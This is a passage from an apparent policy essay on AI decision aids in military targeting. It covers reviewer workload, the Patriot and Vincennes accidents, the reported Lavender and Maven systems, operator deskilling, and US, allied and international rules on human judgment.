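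As volume rises, the first thing reviewers are likely to stop doing is looking for independent evidence. Suppose it takes four minutes to read a nomination and the evidence the system attached to it. At 1,000 nominations a day, the reviewer has ten minutes left for each to look for a newer report or ask another unit. At 3,000, the reviewer has 48 seconds left for each, and has to judge the system's conclusion from evidence that the system selected.

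Rejecting a nomination also usually takes longer than approving it. Suppose a reviewer can approve a strike with one click, but rejecting it takes another eight minutes because the reviewer has to write a justification and answer questions from the unit that wanted the strike. The time available then limits how many nominations reviewers can reject, however many are wrong.

| Nominations a day | Minutes for each | Largest share the reviewers can reject |
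|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 | All |
| 2,000 | 7.2 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 4.8 | 10% |
| 3,600 | 4.0 | None |

If a fifth of 3,000 nominations are wrong, reviewers who recognised all 600 errors could still reject only 300. They would have to approve the other 300, which would make up 11% of all approvals. Reading faster would give them time to reject more, but they would then recognise fewer errors.

It is safer to leave the surplus undecided until the next day, but output targets discourage this because an approval adds to the day's total and a delay does not. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official said that about two weeks into any conflict, the planned target list runs low and commanders start asking how fast the staff can generate more. Branka Marijan, a researcher on military technology, warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate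 War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that human judgment can then become "procedural rather than genuinely reflective", even though a human formally authorises every strike.

The numbers in this example are invented, and real strikes often pass through several people. But a headquarters could measure the same things from its own logs: how many minutes each nomination gets, how often reviewers open a source the system did not supply, and how much longer a rejection takes than an approval.

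### Patriot and the Vincennes

Two well-documented cases, neither involving a language model, show how people act when they have a few minutes or less to judge a machine's information. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of its flight path and because it sent no friendly identification signal.

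Britain's board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little access to other units' information about the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

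Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in the first 30 days. With about 60 Patriot units watching them, even a very rare classification error had millions of chances to occur. The board recommended involving operators more and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

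In both accidents people had formal authority over the system, but their training had made agreeing with it the normal response. The crew that fired on the Tornado also had almost nothing to check the classification against.

The USS Vincennes is the usual counterexample. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off and flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But one operator reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still interrogating the area around the airport, and others reported that the aircraft was descending. The captain had less than four minutes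 between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

Kahn and colleagues describe this as a crew rejecting a correct identification. Fogarty's findings support a narrower account, in which the system held correct data and the crew misread or misreported them. He suggested that they had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. He also thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Nobody seems to have considered an identification from the system and overruled it, so the case is weak evidence of algorithm aversion and better evidence that a status display can fail under stress. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called for displays that made vital data easier to pick out.

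An instruction to trust the machine might have saved the airliner, but crews following a similar instruction were more likely to destroy the Tornado, and it contributed to that loss. Crews therefore need practice in comparing the machine's output with other evidence, and procedures for judging when it is safe to wait.

### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known claims about rushed approval concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender identifies people suspected of belonging to armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct and then approved wide use of the list. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each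 person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

If this is correct, the system's tested accuracy had replaced individual review. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of the remaining errors, since most of the people wrongly listed would also be men. Workload alone would not easily explain such brief checks, because ten reviewers on continuous duty, spending 20 seconds on each name, could process 43,200 names a day, more than the entire reported list. The officers' account suggests instead that reviewers believed the real decision had already been made.

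The Israeli military disputes this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and, in a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), says it is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan likewise call the use of such tools a very preliminary part of targeting. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room". According to later accounts, engineers are also in the room, and only a commander can decide to use force. However, Opinio Juris points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

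The two accounts may differ because the military and its defenders describe the procedure that should apply, while the officers described what they did at particular times early in the war. A target room also seems better suited to reviewing a strike on a building than one on a man who may leave his house within the hour. But this is only a possible explanation, since the officers are anonymous and the military has not published records of review times or rejections against which to check their claims. The experimental finding that Israeli personnel were warier of a machine than of fellow officers does not settle the matter either.

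### What Maven does

More is publicly known about the American Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it using public demonstrations and unpublished documents from its main developer, Palantir. The user works on a map. Image-recognition models search drone and satellite pictures and draw boxes around possible targets. Human analysts then confirm or correct the labels. When the user selects a target, Maven proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it, using factors such as time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Staffs used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

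In 2024, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used a version of Maven that drew on 179 data sources. Using so many sources helps when they are good, but an officer who wants to check Maven's output against an independent source may find that Maven already uses it.

Language models are a later addition. They answer questions about documents and the battlefield, look for patterns in thousands of image detections, and help analysts interpret the enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has powered these functions, but a dispute with the Pentagon has put its future there in doubt. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplies Maven's image-recognition models. An unnamed official at the agency said that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster, but neither figure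 measures whether the targets were correct.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the system's first test with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, "did not go especially well", but that by 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting. CSIS estimates that Maven had about 80,000 users in 2026, extrapolating from the 20,000 reported in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that use doubles every six months.

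### Twenty people for two thousand

The most repeated claim about Maven is that 20 people using it did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from XVIII Airborne Corps exercises, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date to 2022 and CSIS dates to 2023 and 2024. According to the assessment that CSIS quotes, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 cell with about 20 people "in its targeting cell", whereas the earlier cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. The second figure may include many people outside the cell, in which case the two figures are not comparable. An exercise also lacks much of the confusion of a war, and the figure of 20 excludes everyone who built the software and prepared its data.

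Even so, the saving could be very large, because much of the old work was clerical. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said that before these tools people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that split applied to the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. If Maven removed all the gathering, 20 people could spend their whole day on analysis, but total human analysis would still fall by two thirds, from the equivalent of 60 full-time analysts to 20.

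Cukor's percentages were a remark in an interview, so this calculation is only illustrative. But it shows that an enormous gain in efficiency can come with less thought about each target. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but supports this by describing the interface and doesn't measure anyone's judgment. An army that wanted more analysis could keep 100 people in the cell and still cut its staff by 95%.

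### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, an average of just over 300 a day, according to Vision of Humanity. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) only assumes that Maven was central to the pace of the strikes, and reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well it performed.

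| Question | What officials or reporters have stated | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Did Maven set the pace? | It helped to identify targets and choose weapons | How much slower the campaign would have been without it |
| What did language models do? | The Pentagon used Claude through Maven | Which recommendations, if any, a language model wrote |
| Did people decide? | Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said humans always make the final decision to shoot | How long they took and how often they refused |
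| Did they check carefully? | Outside experts say review times were very short | Whether this was true of most strikes |

We cannot tell from the number of strikes how long reviewers spent on each target. A thousand targets struck in a day may have been on a list for months, and reviewers may have examined each one without hurry. Some of the targets probably had been listed in advance, since armed forces keep target lists for likely enemies. The pressure on review would come later, when staff had used up the prepared list and had to find new targets while the strikes continued. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that Cooper had told Washington by July that the list was mostly exhausted. This fits the former official's description of demand outrunning supply, but it does not show that anyone lowered the standard for approval.

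On the first day, a strike destroyed a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts are higher. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Media reports blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Al-Monitor reports that the building had once been part of a military complex. Marijan thinks the likely cause was outdated intelligence rather than AI itself.

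Those explanations are compatible. The record of a military building may once have been correct, like Monday's measurement of the ford, in which case the failure was that nobody compared it with a recent picture. Maven could have contributed by presenting the old record as current, it could have held newer images that no one opened, or it could have had nothing to do with the error. The logs should show which of these happened, so publishing the inquiry would do more to settle the question than further argument about the pace of the war.

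There were also fewer staff who might have supplied an independent check. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, which began in 2022 and called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own team fell from ten people to one. The software did not require these cuts, but they make it more likely that a reviewer's only information about a building is what Maven displays.

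Maven's own effect on civilian harm is hard to determine. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The finding weakens confident claims that AI protects civilians. But AI did not necessarily cause the rise in deaths, because the first Trump administration also relaxed the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks results afterwards. Without such checks, an army cannot tell whether its tools are improving.

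### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that a flood of accurate nominations would be dangerous even if reviewers had enough time and never approved an unlawful strike. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find them all, and software removes that last limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, about 180 times the rate.

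The rule on proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders apply it to one attack at a time, so it does not limit the total harm from many attacks. Ten thousand strikes that are each expected to kill one civilian could all pass the test, and together they would be expected to kill 10,000 people. If software raises the number of strikes tenfold, the harm per strike has to fall by 90% to keep the total unchanged.

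Shereshevsky and Shany consider tightening the rule for strikes that rely on these systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would struggle to define a high-value target, and that a defender might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

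The argument is theoretical, as he acknowledges, and its main weakness is that it assumes limited capacity was what held armies back. A government determined to destroy a city has other ways to do it, and he leaves open whether deeply hostile wars would be less destructive without such systems. Another possible objection is that striking more targets sooner could end a war faster and save lives overall, though the Iran war gives this little support so far. O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months into the war, after strikes on well over 13,000 targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

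### Where the saved time goes

The best reply to these worries is that speed can leave more time for judgment. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that AI can take over technical detail so that people can spend longer on strategic choices and on compliance with the law. Kahn also points out that human control is not always safer. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they do and manual corrections make crashes more likely.

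Kahn is right that adding a person to a process does not make it safe, and she warns that a "human-in-the-loop" can create a false sense of security. But the catapult is more like the collision-avoidance system on airliners than like target selection. The Navy can count failed launches, whereas an officer who approves a strike may not learn for months, if ever, that the target was wrong.

Kahn adds that people would gain this time "in a perfect world". They gain it only if the headquarters does not use all of it for something else. If software cuts the work on each nomination from an hour to ten minutes, a staff that still handles 100 a day saves more than 83 hours a day. It saves nothing if it increases the number to 600 or sends five sixths of its people elsewhere. The effect of a faster system on judgment therefore depends on how commanders set staffing and output, and cannot be predicted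 from its design alone. Commanders could protect the time by limiting how many nominations each reviewer handles in a shift and letting the rest wait.

### Losing the ability to check

More time does little to help reviewers who have lost the skill to do the work themselves. The most direct evidence of such skill loss comes from medicine and does not involve language models. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the drop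 appeared within months.

Most of the evidence on language models concerns what people do while using them. Defense One describes research from the Wharton business school in which users spent less and less time checking answers, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". This is a loss of effort, and people might recover it as soon as they lose the tool. A loss of skill would show up only in a test without the tool, which is how Budzyń and colleagues measured it. An army could test for it by having staffs plan without a model before they receive one and again six months later.

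A paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory warns that wide use of language models makes people's writing and reasoning more alike. Morteza Dehghani, who helped write it, told Defense One that this "washes away signals about who the author is". A commander who has learned which officers exaggerate can no longer rely on that knowledge when the same model polishes all their reports. Dehghani also fears that experienced analysts will stop using the intuitive methods that help them notice rare exceptions, though this is a prediction rather than a result.

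Defense One found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring any of these effects. A former official suggested that deployment had moved too fast to set up monitoring. The risk is greatest for officers who learn the job on the software and never work without it, because they will lack the experience that the first 20-person cells could draw on. People who spent years gathering and comparing reports by hand know where such reports go wrong.

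## What military doctrine and policy require of decision aids

Army planning doctrine assumes a staff of people with that kind of experience. It establishes who decides and what the staff must tell the commander before the decision, which makes it a useful standard for software that takes over staff work.

### What a staff has to tell its commander

The US Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, reserves the choice of plan for the commander, as does joint planning doctrine, which is for headquarters that combine several services. Staff officers may settle routine matters in the commander's name only if the commander has delegated that authority. Commanders also decide which information is important enough to reach them at once. Where possible, they personally write their intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result they want.

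The manual also sets rules for how the staff presents its advice. The courses of action must differ significantly, so three ways of blocking the same bridge would not qualify. In the decision briefing, staff officers present the plans they considered, the assumptions behind them, the wargame results and each plan's advantages, disadvantages and risks, and then recommend one. If they disagree significantly among themselves, they should tell the commander.

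Under these rules, a planner would have to provide more than the name, purpose and sketch map that COA-GPT attached to each plan. In the river example, the staff would present "the ford is impassable" to the commander as an assumption, if they recognised it as one. An officer who got it from a model's summary might well brief it as a fact. The rules were made for briefings by people and don't require anyone to mention that a model summarised the reports the day before.

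British and NATO planning doctrine also leaves the choice of plan to the commander. Both Britain and NATO have AI principles that are not limited to weapons. JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system's outputs, and the system's design to include the means for them to gain that understanding. NATO's 2021 principles require AI applications to be understandable and to have explicit, well-defined uses.

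These principles have an advantage over rules written for weapons because they apply to a language model planner as much as to a missile. But the British principle is loose enough that a designer could claim to meet it either with only "90%" or with the measurement, date and unread reports behind a statement about the ford. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, makes the same complaint about Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026. It says the policy sets principles but no operational standard, although a commander may have to answer for a recommendation "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds".

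### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, is narrower. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

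*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads this phrase as requiring broad human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon. A person need not approve every shot, but might assess the surroundings and decide to launch a weapon that then operates by itself. A Pentagon official made a stronger claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may describe current practice, but the directive's wording requires less.

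The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find, point out and rank possible targets. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons.

The directive applies to software in a missile battery that ranks targets for the operator. If the same software runs on a planning platform, and an officer passes its top-ranked target to an artillery unit, there is a good argument that the directive does not apply, because the platform is not a weapon system, even though the software's influence on the officer may be identical. Maven is harder to classify because it both proposes targets and sends approved orders directly to the software that controls artillery fire.

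CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would remove the boundary between decision aids and weapon systems by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions.

The directive requires covered systems to undergo realistic testing and to have interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that show the system's status and that include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Autonomous weapons generally also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use, unless the deputy secretary waives this review for an urgent military need. Most semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. If the Pentagon declared a target recommender to be semi-autonomous, the recommender would have to meet the design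 and testing rules but would probably not need the senior review.

### Should the directive cover advice?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it should. In their view, policymakers have paid little attention to decision-support systems because they wrongly presume that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgment intact. They would add four requirements to the directive:

- a named person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force
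- careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting
- readable reasoning traces and logs
- legal review of the system as a "means or method of warfare"

Naming an accountable person is easy to check, and the logs would help investigators. The reasoning traces are less useful than they sound, because they may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Reviewing every target at every stage could be counterproductive unless the rule also limited the workload, since a headquarters could comply just by adding signatures. If ten reviewers on continuous duty handled 1,000 nominations a day, they would have 14.4 minutes for each. American joint doctrine divides targeting into six phases, so a separate review in each phase would get only 2.4 minutes.

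In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gives another reason to regulate these tools. Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. If one program does the work of several of them, those checks disappear even though the rules haven't changed.

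The opposing case starts from the law of armed conflict, which applies regardless of what software an army uses. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must not cause excessive civilian harm. The Pentagon already reviews the legality of new weapons, lawyers advise commanders, and commanders are accountable for the result. The official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", according to a CNN article carried by ABC 17 News.

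Restrictions also have drawbacks. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left a lot of information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. A tool that reads such material might find evidence that a building is now a school. William Bender, a retired Air Force general who favours oversight of planning tools, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the tools improve.

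Existing rules establish who is responsible for an attack. They are weaker at preventing the errors that decision aids introduce, because military lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. If a summary omits the only report that a building is now a school, the commander could verify the target in good faith, obtain legal advice and follow every rule about the decision, yet still strike the school. The duty to take feasible precautions might extend to people who fielded a tool they knew was omitting recent reports. But existing law contains no test that a designer could run before delivery, and CNN reported that it places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain an army may use AI.

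That is a good reason to extend some of the directive's rules to decision support. It supports copying the whole directive less strongly, because much of the directive concerns problems such as a weapon losing contact with its operator.

### Memorandum 11 and the overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the memorandum replaced a Biden-era one and put speed of adoption first. It dropped requirements for several layers of review before deployment but kept the language on human accountability. Basumallik and colleagues quote its instruction that the AI systems the Pentagon adopts should respect the chain of command. A planning aid that drafts orders for a commander to sign could satisfy that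 instruction even if the commander had no time to read them.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth, objecting that a 90-day deadline left little time to analyse the risks and warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He was treating advice as something the directive covers, which the 2023 text does not clearly do. He asked for answers by 26 June and told NOTUS the following week that he had not received a reply.

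Michael Horowitz, who wrote the aircraft-identification studies with Kahn, was the Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022. He told NOTUS that he was less worried about a revision, because he expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought Congress could usefully write into law the human role in decisions about force.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. In mid-August, *DoW Directives*, the official list from the Department of War (the administration's secondary name for the Department of Defense), still dated Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023 and recorded no change. No new version seems to have been publicly announced since. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a text without publicising it. Either way, no public revision settles whether the directive covers decision support.

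The military apparently approved a revised edition of its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report of 25 June. The revision is not public, according to SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, so the available accounts are second-hand. A Russian summary, Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), reports that people now initiate every action, but that the doctrine allows for a move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human supervision. The stated reasons are the speed of future combat and adversaries' progress in AI.

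If the summary is accurate, the doctrine anticipates a move from an advisory role to a directive role or beyond, since an action would go ahead unless a supervisor stopped it. SoftwareSeni says this change has already happened and that commanders have only seconds to veto an action. The Life.ru passage supports only a possible future change, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that current technology does not select and engage targets by itself.

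### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress sets much of its military AI policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal year 2026 created three processes that could matter for decision aids, though it does not regulate how they present advice. Basumallik and colleagues describe these processes in detail.

Section 1533 requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, covering performance, testing and documentation. The team must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use and create a process for reviewing and approving uses. If that process were rigorous, a model approved for summarising reports would need a new approval before it could recommend targets.

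However, the Pentagon doesn't have to finish assessing its major AI systems until January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, which includes Maven but could exclude a planner that 40 officers use to prepare strikes. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems, used in the most consequential work, may have very few users. Systems used only for research are also exempt.

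Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including safeguards to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". The committee must report by 31 January 2027, but by the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days whenever it waives Directive 3000.09. Decision aids that the directive does not cover need no waiver, so Congress will not learn about them from these notices.

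The drafts for fiscal year 2027 go further. By mid-October 2026 the House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had been approved only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

The House drafting began with a subcommittee text, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. As quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, it would require guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. The text lists operational planning, target development, matching weapons to targets, and recommendations to engage. Even a tool that only summarised reports about a river ford would probably qualify if planners used it to decide where to fight. Congress would leave the content of the guidelines to the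 Pentagon, which would have a year from enactment to write them.

The Senate committee took the opposite approach and set more detailed requirements, mostly for weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of "target selection data and logic". The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. NOTUS adds that the bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, so it partly covers planning aids. The bill does not define those levels.

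A language model's own explanation would be an unreliable record of "logic". The final law could avoid this problem by specifying which inputs, outputs and human changes a system must record.

The Senate draft also bans AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A model that recommends a launch to a president has arguably not made that decision. This distinction matters because the models that Jensen and colleagues tested sometimes recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

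The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the bill included an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would prevent the removal of people from the kill chain, though Kelly voted against the bill. His own proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), concerns human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons, with advice to commanders at most a secondary subject.

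### What the other bills add

Several senators had introduced separate bills on military AI, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them. Most require a person to keep ultimate authority, but they offer little guidance on how much time, information or independence that person needs, or on which step most needs human judgment. A few clauses come closer to the design of an aid:

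- Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for additional human review.
- Adam Schiff's would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions, and would test how people and machines interact.
- Chris Coons and Jack Reed would sort AI capabilities by how much human judgment each one needs.
- Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study which military jobs AI affects most, and when it improves or degrades people's performance.

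Gillibrand's clause depends on the system's ability to detect its own uncertainty. A planning system that assigns 90% confidence to its wrong recommendations would send none of them for review. Coons and Reed's clause is a form of role scoping. The Senate committee included much of their bill in its text.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would permit certain uses of AI only if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained operators. An early version of Maven would have failed this test. It identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Slotkin's office, presents the bill as a way to adopt validated systems faster within set limits.

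The test measures the machine alone, so passing it would not show that an aid was safe to consult. The icing trial suggests that an aid that is usually right can still make its users perform worse overall. A legislator who wants to protect the final decision should therefore compare how people perform with and without the aid.

### What governments have agreed internationally

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the broadest statement that the United States and its partners have endorsed. More than 50 states support it, but it is not legally binding. It applies to military AI generally. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits, make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. It also calls on states to give each system explicit, well-defined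 uses.

Training is a reasonable remedy, although the West Point study could not show that training was why the cadets made fewer errors. Training also puts the burden on the user, because an officer trained to distrust a single recommendation still has to think of the alternatives not shown on the screen.

The UN talks in Geneva, held under a treaty on conventional weapons, concern lethal autonomous weapons, so they mostly don't cover programs that nominate targets for a person to approve. Such programs can fall outside Directive 3000.09 for the same reason. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI, which affirmed that international law applies to it but set no standards for decision aids.

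The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has addressed these aids more directly. It wants new binding rules for autonomous weapons, and it wants decision-support software to support, not replace, the human judgments the law requires. It has also urged armed forces to preserve time for deliberation. Of all the international recommendations, this call for time comes closest to addressing the problem of a reviewer with 4.8 minutes per target, but it is not binding.

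The United States and China have said less, and put even less in writing. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account says the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. A written version would still have left open the main issue of how much involvement is required, because an officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds also counts as involved in the decision.

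### How far the texts reach into design

The table compares these documents on the three design choices that affect how people use advice.

| Text | Recommendation framing | Confidence display | Role scoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM 5-0 | Several distinct plans, then a recommendation | Assumptions, risks and disagreements, without probabilities | The commander chooses; the rules divide work among people |
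| Directive 3000.09 | Left to the designer | A clear interface and system status, for weapons | An operator selects targets for semi-autonomous weapons |
| 2026 act, Section 1533 | Left to the designer | Performance standards, but no rule for the screen | A process for approving each use |
| House draft for 2027 | Left to Pentagon guidelines | Left to Pentagon guidelines | Names the planning and targeting tasks that need guidelines |
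| Senate draft for 2027 | Left to the designer | Monitoring data and records | Bars AI from the decision to launch nuclear weapons |
| JSP 936 | Left to the designer | Outputs that people can understand | Clear human responsibility and means of control |
| NATO principles | Left to the designer | Understandable applications | Well-defined uses |
| 2023 declaration | Left to the designer | Training in the system's limits | Well-defined uses |

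Role scoping gets the most attention, probably because it resembles the division of authority that armies already write into orders. But most of the texts limit the model's role only at the last step, and none bars it from selecting the reports that every later step depends on.

The texts describe how confidence should be displayed only in general words such as "understandable" and "adequate". None requires a stated probability to be based on a record of past accuracy, so a product might still comply even though its model could generate "90%" as ordinary text.

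Only FM 5-0 regulates how options are framed, and it does so for human staffs. An army could extend that rule to software almost immediately by requiring planning software to present distinct options, the assumptions behind them and any serious disagreement, as a staff officer must. The software might still give three versions of one idea, but a reviewer could cite the rule when sending them back.

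Legislators have a sensible reason to avoid specifying screen designs. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date in six months, and a law that fixed the wording of a display would become outdated just as quickly. A requirement based on results would last longer. The assessment framework due in June 2027 could require testers to plant errors in an aid's output, give the output to trained staff at a realistic pace, and report how many errors the staff catch and how much sound advice they reject. Designers could then choose any wording, display or division of tasks that passed the test.

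## What armed forces are buying

An army can write such a test into a contract without waiting for a law. Few contracts for planning software are public, so it is hard to tell whether any army has done this. Outsiders have to rely on announcements, strategy documents and suppliers' publications. The table summarizes the information from these sources on three American purchases: Thunderforge, which helps two regional headquarters make plans; Agent Network, which searches intelligence and proposes options, including targets; and GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for the whole Pentagon workforce.

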